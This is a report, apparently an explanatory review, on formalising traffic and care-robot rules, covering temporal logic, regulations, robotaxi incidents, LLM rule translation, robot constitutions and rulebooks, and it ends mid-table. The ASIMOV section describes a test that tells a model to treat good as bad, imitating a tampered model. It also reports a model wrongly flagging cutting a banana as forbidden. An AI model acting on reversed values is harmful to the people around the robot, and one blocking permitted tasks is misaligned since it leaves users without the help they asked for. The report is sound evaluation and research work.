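Rizaldi and Althoff began this line of work in 2015 by proposing to write traffic rules in formal logic, so that a manufacturer could show after an accident that its car had obeyed them. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes how researchers then formalised three German overtaking rules in linear temporal logic, which cannot express specific time limits, and verified them with a proof assistant.

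A car on a motorway has to obey all the rules that apply there, so a specification has to cover them all. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll noted in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) that nobody had yet produced a consistent set of rules even for a restricted area of operation, and they supplied one for dual carriageways. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues formalised motorway rules the same year in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They drew on court decisions as well as the StVO and the Vienna Convention, because judges have often settled what the written rules leave open.

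Maierhofer and others extended the method to urban intersections in 2022, including traffic lights and right-of-way rules. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff reviewed earlier work and found only two publications that considered judicial decisions and feedback from lawyers, so most formal traffic rules until then were engineers' interpretations of the law.

*Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) describes a project that included lawyers from the start. Researchers, a carmaker, a law firm and a software company formalised 111 StVO rules for motorway driving. They first clarified the legal terms, then defined basic concepts such as "vehicle" and "in front of", and built the rules from these concepts.

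The team wrote two versions of each rule because so many terms were vague. One version detects when a car has certainly obeyed the rule, and the other when it has certainly broken it. For the safe distance at 108 km/h, a team might count 54 metres or more as certain compliance and less than 27 metres as a certain violation. A gap of 40 metres would then satisfy neither version, and a person would have to judge it. This reflects the vagueness of the rule more accurately than a single threshold, but it doesn't help a car that must decide where to drive. The simplest solution is for the car to follow the first version and for the investigator to use the second.

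Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) surveyed the field in October 2025 in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* and found that most research still covered only a subset of the rules, such as those for motorways or basic traffic signals. They call it daunting to encode the full traffic code of even one jurisdiction and keep it up to date. Some groups now use language models to translate the rules into specifications faster.

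### Checking recorded traffic and planned actions

Researchers can run their formulas on recordings of ordinary drivers. One widely used collection, highD, contains drone footage of about 110,000 vehicles on German motorways and gives each vehicle's position 25 times a second. Software uses these positions to work out, at every moment, which vehicle is in front of which, how fast each one is moving and how large the gap is. It then evaluates the formula and reports which vehicles broke the rule and when.

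Some versions of temporal logic also measure the margin by which a driver obeys or breaks a rule. If the safe distance is 20 metres, a driver who keeps 25 has a margin of +5, and one who keeps 12 has a margin of −8. Manas and his co-authors describe how other researchers used such margins to train a neural network that predicts when another driver is about to break a rule, for instance by changing lanes illegally. These predictions help a driverless car because a planner designed on the assumption that everyone obeys the law is unprepared when someone does not.

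These measurements depend on assumptions about the driver's reaction time and the condition of the brakes, which a drone cannot film. At 108 km/h on a dry road, a driver who keeps 30 metres behind the next car is lawful if the researchers assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds but unlawful if they assume one second. A high rate of violations may also mean that the formula is stricter than the law. For example, if another car cuts in 10 metres ahead, the driver behind immediately breaks the distance rule despite doing nothing wrong, so the formula needs a defeater that gives the driver a few seconds to drop back.

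The same formulas can check an action before the car carries it out. In Lin, Illing and Althoff's *SANDRA* (2025), a language model proposes several driving actions, such as braking in the current lane, and ranks them. For each action, software computes which positions and speeds the car could reach over the next few moments without colliding or breaking a traffic rule. If at some point no such positions and speeds remain, the software rejects the action and checks the next. If it rejects them all, the car carries out a prepared fail-safe manoeuvre.

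The software slightly overestimates what the car can reach, so if it finds nowhere the car can lawfully go, that proves no lawful path exists. If it does find somewhere, that is strong evidence of a lawful path but not proof. The check also relies on predictions of what other road users will do.

### Words that resist a formula

"Safe distance" was comparatively easy to formalise because its purpose, as given in the StVO (Germany's road traffic regulations), is to be able to stop in time, and the distance needed for that can be calculated from physics. Terms such as "reasonable" and "when safe" have no comparable test.

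California law forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent", whatever the posted limit. Part of this can be calculated, since a driver should be able to stop within the distance they can see. A car whose sensors reach 40 metres ahead, and which reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², can do so from 83 km/h. But that speed would be clearly unreasonable on a narrow street lined with parked cars outside a primary school. An engineer could add terms for schools and parked cars, but the specification would still omit other relevant circumstances, such as a nearby ice-cream van that might draw children into the road.

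Manas and colleagues describe two ways to address the problem. Maierhofer's group took numbers from court rulings and established rules of thumb, such as the half-speedometer rule. Another team analysed hundreds of human lane changes to find how much sideways movement typically counts as interfering with another vehicle. This second method has some legal logic, because courts also ask what a reasonable driver would do. But it measures what is common, so where most drivers tailgate, it would make tailgating lawful. A further project allows cars to exceed speed limits by 5%, to match how strictly police enforce them, although this would still break the law as written.

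Exceptions can reintroduce vague words that engineers have removed from the main rule. The ban on crossing a solid line is easy to check, but one framework covered by the survey lets a car cross the line to pass a stalled vehicle "if done with caution", so the system must also recognise caution. Some planning systems instead rank the rules and break the least important one when they cannot obey them all.

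### Taking a car across a border

A carmaker that has encoded one country's rules still has to adapt them for the next. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design*, consider a British driverless car that its designers want to sell in the United States. They label every rule with its country and a level from 1 to 4:

- 4: mandatory or prohibited
- 3: desirable
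- 2: recommended
- 1: permitted

When two rules conflict, the higher-level rule takes precedence. If the levels are equal, the destination country's rule can take precedence. The table applies this to some of the paper's examples, which simplify both countries' laws.

| Subject | UK rule and level | US rule and level | Result for a car going to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the road | Drive on the left (4) | Drive on the right (4) | Drives on the right |
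| Turning at a red light | Prohibited (4) | Allowed (1) | Does not turn |
| Headlights in poor daytime visibility | Recommended (2) | Mandatory in some states (4) | Turns them on |
| Front number plate | Mandatory (4) | Not required in some states (1) | Keeps the plate |
| Minor damage | Drivers may leave it to insurers (1) | Report it to the police above a set amount, such as $500 (4) | Reports it above that amount |

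The rules on turning at a red light show a weakness in the method, which ranks rules by strictness regardless of whether they are in force. The British ban has level 4 and the American permission only level 1, so the ban takes precedence and the car waits at every red light in Texas, where British law does not apply. Waiting is legal there because drivers are allowed to turn but don't have to, but it would annoy the drivers behind.

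Designers can avoid this by choosing a different strategy from the three that Yu and colleagues offer. "Minimal adjustment" adopts the higher-priority rules and keeps any of the original country's rules that do not conflict with them, which keeps costs low. "Maximum consistency" follows all the rules of the country with the highest priority, so a car adapted for the US could turn on red. "Caution first" keeps all the requirements of both countries that do not conflict. It suits number plates better than driving behaviour, because an extra plate does not obstruct other road users.

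The paper's account of US law omits many details, including that drivers must normally stop before turning on red, that a sign can forbid the turn, and that New York City bans it unless a sign allows it. A driverless car therefore needs local rules as well as national ones. The electronic traffic regulations described earlier could supply these rules, and a US Federal Highway Administration document lists right turns on red among the uses of the agency's own proposed data framework.

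In one pair of rules in the paper, both countries require drivers to give way to emergency vehicles "when safe to do so". The comparison therefore shows nothing to adapt, but the car has to give way towards a different side of the road in each country, and the two countries' courts may disagree about what is safe.

### What regulators ask for

The new regulations for driverless vehicles require evidence that the vehicle obeys traffic law. They mostly leave the method to the manufacturer, and none requires the manufacturer to write the law as formulas.

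On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must show in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads that it follows traffic rules. They must also submit to audits of their safety management, record safety data and monitor their vehicles after sale. The January draft relied on a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, and set no single performance figure (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

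A manufacturer could use formal rules in that argument, for example by showing that its car kept the calculated distance throughout a million simulated kilometres. An assessor would still have to ask who chose the reaction time and braking figures.

The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others. These countries have six months from 30 July to object (United Nations, 2026), and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. It should therefore take effect in January 2027. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

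The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) established an EU procedure for approving driverless vehicles, but it leaves their use in traffic, including where they may drive, to the member states.

China has gone further towards turning traffic rules into a checklist. Researchers under its Ministry of Public Security have developed 398 criteria, grouped around 12 driving tasks, for testing whether a vehicle obeys traffic rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* (2025). Testers apply them in simulation, on closed sites and on public roads, and a pilot project already uses them. On 30 July 2026, China also published a mandatory standard for automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs reports will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

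In Britain, *Automated vehicles* (2026), a government consultation that opened in June, proposes ten broad principles for deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself. The first is that it should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code. The Code contains both legal duties, marked "must", and advice, marked "should", and the principle covers both. The two-second gap between cars, which is only advice for human drivers, would become part of the standard for driverless ones. At 108 km/h, this gap is 60 metres, three times what the formula gives on a dry road.

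The draft's overall standard is a "careful and competent" human driver, which is higher than the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. One respondent to an earlier call for evidence and one participant in a public workshop suggested a numerical target instead, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions. The government declined, partly because British trials are too small to yield statistically significant results, and partly because collision figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. It prefers behaviours that an examiner can test beforehand. It also wants any comparison to be with human drivers who follow the traffic rules, which should discourage manufacturers from treating speeding as normal.

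In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the transport technology association ITS UK supports the consultation's principles but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. An examiner cannot judge whether a car drives carefully until someone has defined "careful", and engineers face the same difficulty with "safe distance".

In the United States, the federal government regulates how vehicles are built, and the states regulate how people drive them. A driverless car falls under both, because its driver is part of the vehicle. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked in January for public comments on the UN draft, including any conflicts with existing federal standards. The United States voted for the regulation in June, but the vote alone does not change American law. NHTSA would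 first have to bring some or all of the text into its own rules, or explain in writing why it could not. In the meantime, the states hold much of the control over driverless services. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires companies to obtain state authorisation before running driverless commercial services, and allows the state to suspend that authorisation.

### School buses and fire engines

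Texas law on school buses already reads almost like a specification. A driver who approaches a bus that has stopped for children and is flashing its signals must stop before reaching it. The driver may not proceed until the bus moves off, the bus driver waves them on or the signals stop. In temporal logic:

□(*approaching stopped bus* ∧ *signals flashing* → ¬*pass* W (*bus moves* ∨ *driver waves* ∨ *signals off*))

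The symbol ∨ means "or", and W means "until", although the awaited event need not ever happen. The formula contains no vague words, yet robotaxis still broke the rule repeatedly.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo robotaxi driving around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus. According to Waymo, the bus was partly blocking a driveway that the car was leaving, and the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from there.

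If so, a car that applied the formula to what its sensors detected would have treated the signals as off and the rule as inapplicable. A careful human driver who sees a school bus standing in the road with children around it assumes that the signals are on. Engineers could write that assumption into the rule by treating every stopped school bus as signalling until the car detects that the bus's signals are off. The car would then sometimes wait behind an empty parked bus, which seems a minor drawback.

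In Austin, Texas, the school district counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo vehicles between August and November 2025, some of them after Waymo had changed its software to fix the problem. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December, and after further cases the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026. The recall treated a breach of state traffic law as a vehicle defect under federal law.

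Waymo does not publish its traffic rules as formulas, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rule, the perception system or the planner was at fault in the Austin cases. The cases still show the value of having a written property to test against. Before releasing new software, engineers could run it on every recorded encounter with a school bus and count the violations of the formula above.

California requires drivers to give way to an approaching emergency vehicle by pulling over to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any junction, and stopping until it has passed. In 2023 San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in its way, some by stopping where fire engines needed to pass. A car that stops in the middle of a narrow street, instead of at the kerb, can block the vehicle it is supposed to let through.

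That August, a fire engine on its way to an emergency hit a Cruise robotaxi. The engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get round traffic at a red light. Cruise said that its car had recognised the engine and the siren but had failed to predict the engine's path in time. Fire engines may lawfully break traffic rules that bind other drivers, so a car that uses those rules to predict how vehicles will move will make mistakes about fire engines. California's motor vehicle department asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated.

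Fire crews also give orders that appear in no traffic code, such as a shout to reverse away from a hose. Britain's eighth principle would require vehicles to respond safely to instructions from the emergency services. California has added a rule, in force since July 2026, that relies less on the vehicle's ability to interpret instructions. Emergency officials can send a company the boundary of an area, and the company must direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it within two minutes.

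### Who gets the ticket

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver, so they contacted Waymo.

California has since changed its law so that, from July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must forward it to the motor vehicle department. The department can investigate and restrict or withdraw the company's permit, though the notice itself is not a fine. Texas took a more direct approach in 2017 by making the owner of the automated driving system its operator under traffic law, whether or not the owner is in the car.

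In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The company behind an authorised vehicle is accountable to the regulator, which will be able to fine it, order it to make changes or suspend the authorisation. A licensed operator has further duties when nobody in the vehicle could take over the driving.

A traffic fine is meant to change one driver's habits. It means little to a robotaxi company, but the fault that caused the violation may be present in every car that runs the same software, as it was in Austin. Regulating the company's permit or software therefore suits driverless vehicles better than ticketing does, if somebody collects the violations and notices the pattern. In Austin, the school district did this using cameras on its buses.

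## Can a language model apply written rules directly?

Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language, could help robots follow written rules in three ways. They can translate a law into logic that another program enforces. They can help people write rules and repair faulty ones. A robot can also use a model as it works to interpret rules written in plain language and decide what they require.

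A person can catch a bad translation or suggestion before the robot starts work. If the model interprets the rules during a task, a misreading can directly affect how the robot moves unless engineers add another check.

### Translating a traffic rule into Prolog

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, translate 20 rules into Prolog, a programming language for logical reasoning. The rules came from German court decisions about solid white lines on roads. One of them forbids drivers on a road with such a line to use the oncoming lane for overtaking. A single prompt took the model through four stages:

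1. **Roles.** The model identifies who acts (the driver), what they do (overtake), how (in the oncoming lane), under what condition (a solid white line), and whether the rule is a duty, a ban or a permission. It also lists unstated facts, such as that the line separates opposing traffic.
2. **Scene.** It describes the situation in words. Here, a driver behind a slower vehicle would have to cross the line to pass it.
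3. **Logic.** It writes the rule in Prolog and explains how the code relates to the text.
4. **Output.** It puts all the results into a standard format, so that a reader can trace each condition back to the original sentence.

With simpler names and fewer conditions than the original, the code is:

```
prohibited(overtake(Driver, Car)) :-
    in_lane(Driver, Lane),
    in_lane(Car, Lane),
    oncoming(Other, Lane),
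    solid_line_between(Lane, Other),
    would_use(Driver, Other).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and the commas at the ends of lines mean "and". The program prohibits overtaking if both vehicles are in the same lane, a solid line separates that lane from an oncoming lane, and the driver would use the oncoming lane to pass. It does not prohibit passing a bicycle without touching the line, and another of the 20 rules allows this.

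The unstated facts need checking as much as the code does. The model inferred that a road with a solid white line has at least one lane in each direction. This is not always true, and several other rules concern a solid line along the edge of the road. The mistake caused no error here because the code separately requires an oncoming lane.

The four-stage prompt correctly translated 15 of the 20 rules. A simpler prompt with 19 worked examples correctly translated 12 from ordinary English and 11 from a stricter English meant to be easier to turn into logic. However, the four-stage prompt failed on a ban on crossing an edge line to park on the verge, which the simpler prompt translated correctly from both kinds of English.

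The translations contained several types of error. In one from ordinary English, a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left became a lane for traffic doing both. All the methods failed on a rule that forbids drivers to start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to pass without crossing the line, because they lost the connection between the narrow lane and the ban. Prolog has no built-in operators for time, so an instruction to stop until the light turns green tended to become an indefinite ban. Vague terms were often kept as names without being defined. For example, "safe distance" became a condition called `safe_distance`, and someone would still have to specify the distance in numbers.

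People found these errors by comparing each program with the original rule. Prolog would have run the version with "and" instead of "or" without reporting a problem. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but as long as a noticeable share of translations is wrong, someone who understands both traffic law and Prolog has to check them all.

### Helping people write and repair rules

Tools that check rules for conflicts normally treat the names in the rules as arbitrary labels. Suppose one rule requires a robot with a low battery to mute its notifications, and another requires it to send the user a warning. A person would notice the conflict immediately, but the tool treats muting and warning as unrelated actions and doesn't report it.

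In 2024, *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* described an attempt to supply the missing common sense with a language model from OpenAI. The model was given the names in a rule set and suggested relations between them, such as that two actions cannot happen together or that one must come before another. A program removed suggestions that contradicted each other, and then an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist accepted or rejected the rest.

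The researchers applied this method to the nine systems that LEGOS-SLEEC had already checked. The model suggested 103 relations, and the reviewers accepted 53. The quality varied widely. For a car that gives priority to emergency vehicles, 19 of the 25 suggestions were wrong. But the accepted relations revealed 13 faults that the earlier check had missed, including six vacuous conflicts, in which a rule can never be obeyed once it applies. Nine of the 13 were in the rules for a robot that helps assess patients in an emergency department.

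Reviewing the suggestions took only 4 to 30 minutes per system and helped find six rules that could not work. The reviewers co-wrote the paper but had not developed the method. Their review was essential because a false claim that two actions exclude each other could make the tool report a nonexistent conflict.

The same study compared ways of writing rules from scratch. A lawyer and a doctor, who followed a structured procedure but had no checking tool, wrote 57 rules for a robot that supports people with dementia. Their rules contained 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. A philosopher and a psychologist used the full process, including the checks, and ended with 26 rules and no remaining faults. The full process took at least twice as long. With only two people in each group, some of the difference may come from the people rather than the method.

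*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* covers the next step, fixing a conflict that a model checker has found. The checker reports the conflict as a list of events and clock ticks, which means little to most lawyers. The tool uses a language model to describe the scenario in plain English, explain why the rules conflict, and suggest two repairs.

Two small groups of experts in fields such as law and ethics had 25 minutes to fix four problems in a rule set with the model's help. One group fixed all four in twelve and a half minutes and the other in 25. Working by hand on the other rule set, each group fixed only two before time ran out. Both groups did the assisted task first, so the benefit of practice, if any, should have gone to the work by hand. Participants found the explanations useful but had some trouble with incorrect syntax.

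The study measured how quickly people removed conflicts, not how well they repaired the rules. For example, deleting a rule that protects a resident's privacy removes any conflict involving that rule. A carer who accepts the model's first suggestion because the checker then reports no errors may have made the robot's behaviour worse.

### Robot constitutions

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers put at the start of a model's instructions. The model can then judge whether a proposed action would violate a rule. No one has to translate the rules into logic, and a care home could change them by editing a text file.

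In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested hundreds of constitutions. In March 2025 they released ASIMOV, a set of test questions about which actions are undesirable. For some of the questions, they started with images of everyday tasks in homes and offices. A language model generated a dangerous addition to each scene, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator drew it. The language model then generated several contexts for each picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each context. For example, picking up the chainsaw to cut off a table leg is fine for a demolition robot but not for a butler clearing the table. Other questions came from American hospital records of injuries.

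The language model also wrote rules to prevent the hypothetical bad outcomes it had generated, and software combined these rules into constitutions. The model could improve a rule by looking for a case in which the rule gave a bad result and then amending it, up to ten times. This resembles the search for defeaters, but no group of people decides which exceptions are justified.

People voted on whether instructions were undesirable, which produced 1,140 labels. The score is the share of labels that the model matched. In a second test, the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying any constitution. This imitates a model that someone has tampered with. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024:

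| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal score | Score with good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended once | 650 | 83.0% | 56.5% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two scores in the last row. In normal use, that constitution improved the score by only about four points. Even this comparison is not entirely fair, because the model answered an easier question when it had a constitution. It judged whether an instruction violated the rules, whereas without a constitution it judged whether the instruction was undesirable.

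The constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3%. Three words give very little guidance, so the model must have relied mostly on what it already knew about harm. The normal scores therefore show that the model's judgement often agreed with people's, but not that it can follow a detailed code.

The reversed test is more informative about the rules. A specific rule, such as a ban on leaving a fenced area, leaves the model little room to apply its own idea of good and bad. But the longest constitution in the table is about as long as a short novel, and a nurse or a resident's daughter is unlikely to read it closely enough to object to a bad rule. The constitution therefore loses one of the main advantages of written rules.

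These constitutions also came from imagined accidents, not from laws or professional codes. Sermanet and colleagues suggest adding rules from industrial safety standards and recommend editing a constitution for each place. One generated rule forbade the robot to touch door handles without adult supervision. That might suit some hospitals, but it could confine a home robot to one room. In a live demonstration, the model flagged cutting a banana as a violation because its constitution protected fragile items. The model had supplied its own definition of "fragile", which was wrong. A formal rule would have required someone to define the word beforehand.

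*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), released in the same month, is a similar test based on 824 films, novels and other works, mostly science fiction. A language model recalled important decisions by robots and AI systems in these works and invented alternatives. Three people labelled the possible answers to 51 questions, and the main scores cover only the 189 answers on which all the labels agreed. The model matched the labels on 79.4% of these answers without a constitution and on 95.8% with the best one. The decisions in the original stories matched them on only 21.2%.

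The questions with unanimous answers were probably the easy ones, and the model already knew the stories. The best constitution was Asimov's three laws with one amendment. On the ASIMOV benchmark, the constitution with the same name and length scored slightly lower than using no constitution. A care home therefore could not rely on a high score from someone else's scenarios, and would have to test its constitution on situations its own residents face.

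### Following a limit in the instructions

The first *Gemini Robotics* (2025) report found that a model trained for robots did about as well on ASIMOV as the general model it came from. A harder version, ASIMOV-2.0, followed in September 2025. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a part of ASIMOV-2.0 that comes closer to testing whether a model can apply a written rule.

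The instructions give the robot's physical limits. For example, it can lift up to 10 kg with one arm, needs both arms for anything from 10 to 20 kg, and may not lift anything heavier. The user then asks the model to point to the objects in a picture that it can safely handle. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75% across models.

In the same test, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each identified the most likely type of injury from a written description more than 90% of the time. When the descriptions were replaced with videos, accuracy fell by 40 percentage points for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude Opus 4.1. Writing a rule in plain English does not solve this grounding problem. A weight limit, for example, is easy to understand, but applying it requires estimating how much a box weighs from its appearance.

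Models did better when they reasoned longer before answering, and Jindal and colleagues improved compliance further by training models on such limits. But robots often need small, fast models that can run on board, and these generally scored lower than large ones.

All these scores are for models that developers have since replaced. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, reports that Google DeepMind introduced another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *ARC* argues that testing a model this way does not establish what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site. For example, a robot could pass every general safety test and still film in a care home's bathroom when the home's policy forbids it.

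According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's robots combine the model's reasoning about safety with separate low-level systems, such as those for avoiding collisions. The low-level systems can stop an arm from hitting someone, but they cannot detect whether opening the curtains would expose that person to view.

### Combining a language model with a formal check

In SANDRA, a driving system by Lin and colleagues, a language model ranks possible actions and formal software then tests them. In their experiments, the software could check three German traffic rules: keep a safe distance, do not brake abruptly without reason, and obey the speed limit.

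In one test, a car was approaching traffic lights at about 28 km/h, and the user told it to "drive faster". OpenAI's GPT-4o first proposed accelerating into the right lane, and then proposed moving there at constant speed. The software found that both would lead to a collision. The model's last proposal, to slow down in the current lane, was safe but not lawful, because the car was already too close to the one in front and could not restore a safe distance without braking abruptly. The software rejected this proposal too, and the car carried out its fail-safe plan and stopped.

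Lin and colleagues also used a simulator to compare SANDRA with DiLu, a language-model driver without a formal check. The table gives the results for dense traffic on a four-lane motorway, with 30 runs of up to 30 steps each. In both versions of SANDRA, the model's instructions included the three traffic rules in words, and the software allowed for a wide range of possible movements by other vehicles.

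| System | Runs without a collision | Average steps with no collision or rule violation | Distance in completed runs | Steps using the fail-safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 | 94.8 m | None available |
| SANDRA, checking only for collisions | 100% | 14.1 | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SANDRA, also checking traffic rules | 100% | 20.9 | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

In both SANDRA rows, the model had the same rules in its instructions, but adding the formal check to enforce them raised the number of fully lawful steps by almost half. In a separate test, adding the text of the rules to the prompt only slightly improved the safety of the model's first choice.

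Enforcement made the car slower, and it had to use its fail-safe plan more than a quarter of the time, partly because the simulator usually started it too close to the vehicle ahead. Even the strictest version broke at least one rule in about nine of the 30 steps. When no lawful action exists, a formal check can only reject every proposal.

The language model was also slow. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 167 metres. A much smaller model running locally took 0.67 seconds, and the formal check took only 0.033 seconds. The software could check all 12 combinations of actions faster than the language model could answer. In this experiment, the model was useful for choosing a sensible action, but the software could have found a lawful one without it. The model would probably contribute more in a care home, where nobody could list every action in advance.

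Calinescu and colleagues propose training a home-care robot on examples that obey or break its rules, such as calling for help after a fall with and without the person's agreement. Separate software would then enforce the same rules while the robot works. Training should make violations rarer, so the software would have to intervene less often.

### Does rewording change the answer?

A formal rule always gives the same verdict for the same inputs. A language model can come close to this if engineers turn off the randomness in its answers, but it may still give different answers to two texts that mean the same thing to a person.

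Zin and colleagues turned off the model's randomness, but with the simpler prompt it still translated seven of the 20 traffic rules correctly from only one of the two kinds of English. The worked examples in the prompt changed along with the wording of the rules, so the rewording may not explain all seven differences.

The other experiments provide similar evidence. In the one where a model suggested relations between names, the model was less likely to contradict itself on similar questions if it had to give a reason before its answer. Sermanet and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro seven dangerous driving commands, such as driving into a pedestrian, without giving it a constitution. It recognised five as dangerous. It recognised all seven when the prompt also told it to reason step by step and reminded it that the situation was real.

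With Asimov's three laws as the constitution, GPT-4 Turbo scored 92.0% on the injury questions and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 87.6%. Updating a robot's language model may therefore change how the robot applies its rules, even if the rules stay the same.

None of these experiments reworded a single rule or scene while keeping everything else the same. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could write the curtain rule in twenty equivalent ways, show the model the same hundred scenes with each version, and count how often its decision changed. A regulator could require this test before approving a robot that reads its rules in plain language.

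A language model can interpret "with caution" or respond to a situation that no rule anticipated, but its decisions can be inconsistent. A formal rule gives repeatable decisions that engineers can prove things about, but someone has to define its terms first. The dressing robot could use both. The model would answer a narrow question, such as whether the user is dressed, and a formal rule would then decide what to do with the curtains. The model might still answer wrongly and cause the robot to expose someone, but any proof about the rule itself would hold.

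## When should a robot break a rule, and is following the rules enough?

A van has broken down in front of a driverless car on a two-way road. The centre line is solid, and the car cannot pass the van without crossing it. Three rules apply: avoid collisions, do not cross the line, and make progress towards the destination. While the van stays there, the car has to break at least one of them.

Engineers can settle this in advance by ranking the rules. The car compares its options on the highest rule and uses each lower rule only to break a tie. In the table, 0 means the car obeys the rule and 1 means it breaks it.

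| Option | Avoid collisions | Do not cross the line | Make progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross when the oncoming lane is clear | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross into oncoming traffic | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the rules rank in the order of the columns. The collision rule eliminates crossing into traffic and leaves the other two options tied. The line rule then favours waiting, so the car never applies the progress rule. It waits as long as the van is there, because no delay can outweigh a higher rule. If the engineers swap the last two rules, the car crosses the line as soon as the road is clear.

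Both versions of the car have the same rules and are equally careful to avoid collisions. They behave differently because someone made a small ethical judgement about whether keeping to a painted line matters more than continuing a blocked journey, and that judgement appears only in the ranking of the rules.

Neither ranking is quite right. The car gets stuck behind the van if the rule against crossing the line ranks above making progress, but if progress ranks higher, the car would also cross the line to overtake a slow tractor.

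### The British rule on solid lines

British law handles the case of the van by adding exceptions to the rule. Rule 129 of the Highway Code, in *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, covers double white lines where the nearer line is solid. Drivers may cross that line if necessary, provided the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less.

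An engineer can add these exceptions to the line rule as defeaters. Crossing the line to pass the van when the road is clear then breaks no rule, so the car passes under either ranking. If the line rule still ranks above progress, the car stays behind a tractor doing 15 mph, as the law requires.

The conflict therefore came from encoding the law without its exceptions. This mistake is easy to make because the ban on overtaking and its exceptions are in different places. Rule 165, in *Using the road (159 to 203)*, forbids overtaking across a solid line but refers the reader to Rule 129 ("but see Rule 129"). The underlying regulations, in *The significance of particular signs in Schedule 9*, contain further exceptions that Rule 129 omits, such as avoiding an accident or obeying a uniformed police officer. If an engineer copied only Rule 129, the car might refuse to cross the line when an officer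 directed it to.

The exceptions also need interpretation. The last car in a queue at a red light is also a stationary vehicle, so "necessary" must be interpreted in a way that doesn't allow a driverless car to overtake the whole queue. Someone must also decide how the car tells a broken-down van from one that is about to move, perhaps by its hazard lights or by how long it has been stopped.

Legislators and engineers cannot write an exception for every possible conflict between rules, so ranking the rules is still useful for the conflicts they miss.

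### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking method used at the driverless-car company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between them. Each rule assigns a number to a complete course of events, including the movements of other road users. Zero means full compliance, and higher numbers mean worse violations.

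The car uses these numbers when it has to break a rule. Suppose the speed limit is 45 km/h and the rule scores 0 for staying below it and 1 for anything else. A car that has to exceed the limit then has no reason to exceed it only slightly. The rule could instead multiply the time spent above the limit by the largest excess. Driving at 50 km/h for two seconds then scores 10, while driving at 120 km/h for a minute scores 4,500. For collisions, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone still slows down as much as possible.

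A rulebook can leave some pairs of rules unranked. Write *r*(*x*) for how badly outcome *x* violates rule *r*. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if:

for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a higher-ranked rule *r*′ with *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*).

In other words, an outcome may do worse on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. In an example from the paper, a car approaches an obstacle and has four possible paths:

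| Path | Gets past the obstacle | Stays in its lane | Leaves enough room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the obstacle | No | Yes | No |
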